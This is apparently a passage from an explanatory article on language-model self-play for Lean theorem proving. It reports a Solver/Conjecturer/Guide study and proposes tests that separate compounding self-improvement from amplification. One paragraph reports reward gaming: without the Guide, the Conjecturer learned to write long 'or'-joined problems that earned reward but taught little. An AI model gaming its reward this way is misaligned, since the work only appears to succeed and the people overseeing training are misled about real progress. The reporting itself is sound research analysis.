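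The model plays three roles. The Solver attempts every problem eight times per round. For each problem still unsolved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler related one. The Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model, rates the new problem's relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is this rating multiplied by a difficulty score. As in Absolute Zero, the difficulty score is highest for problems the Solver can barely solve, but here the easiest 30% of problems in each batch also score zero.

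Self-play solved more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning and more than repeated sampling from the original model. It eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, which is hard to explain as a simple shift towards answers the model already favoured. The share of problems solved in eight attempts also kept rising.

Bailey and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model had about 1,600 attempts at each problem over 200 rounds, while the larger one had four. Its count also included every problem it solved at any point. The result shows how much a long run can add, but it doesn't show that the smaller model became the better prover.

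Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to write long statements joined by "or", which were hard enough to earn a reward but taught the Solver little. More than 80% of its problems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% in the original set. A frozen Conjecturer avoided this, but the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote. When the Conjecturer didn't see the unsolved problems and had no Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

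Gains still slowed. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved and estimated a ceiling of 67.1%, about seven points above ordinary reinforcement learning. The type of curve they chose always has a ceiling, so the fit can't show that one exists. They expect harder problems to require a Guide that keeps learning.

The run relied on a lot of outside help. Lean checked every proof, and the target problems came from existing collections. GPT-5 mini removed problems that were impossible to prove, and GPT-4.1 mini supplied 2,048 examples to teach the Guide its output format. The researchers refined the Guide's instructions by looking for flaws in the Conjecturer's output.

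Scale may explain part of the contrast with shorter experiments. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, argued in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Interconnects) that academic experiments use far less computation than those at leading laboratories. Small runs may mostly teach formatting and bring out habits the model already has, while larger ones could teach new behaviour.

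### How to tell compounding from amplification

A convincing test would use fresh problems and several model families, and include a frozen model and a run with random rewards. Fresh problems matter because many benchmarks resemble their training sets too closely. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a benchmark's training set gave almost the same score as training on its test set.

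To show that a model has gained new abilities, researchers need to compare it with the original over many attempts per problem. If the original fails all $n$ attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.2% after 1,408. Pass@k should also rise at large $k$, not only at small $k$. Bailey and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard, but they measured progress on the same problems that the model trained on. Testing the final Solver on new theorems, with as many attempts as the original model, would show whether its gains extend beyond the training problems.

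New abilities alone don't show that gains compound, because each round could still add less than the last. Raw gains can be misleading, since a model near the top of a test has less room to improve. A better measure is the share of remaining failures that each round removes. In Strozzi's experiment, that share fell from about 13% to 4% on the easy tasks and from 8% to 5% on the hard ones, so the slowdown wasn't only due to having fewer tasks left to solve.

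The most direct test would measure whether training makes a model better at improving itself. Researchers could have the original model and one that has completed several rounds of self-training each generate and select training data for the same new tasks. They would then train identical copies of the original model on the two datasets, using equal amounts of data and computation. If the later model's data produced a larger gain on fresh problems, and data from still later rounds produced even larger gains, self-training would be increasing the model's ability to improve itself. Equal or shrinking gains would point to amplification, even if the later model scored higher on every benchmark.
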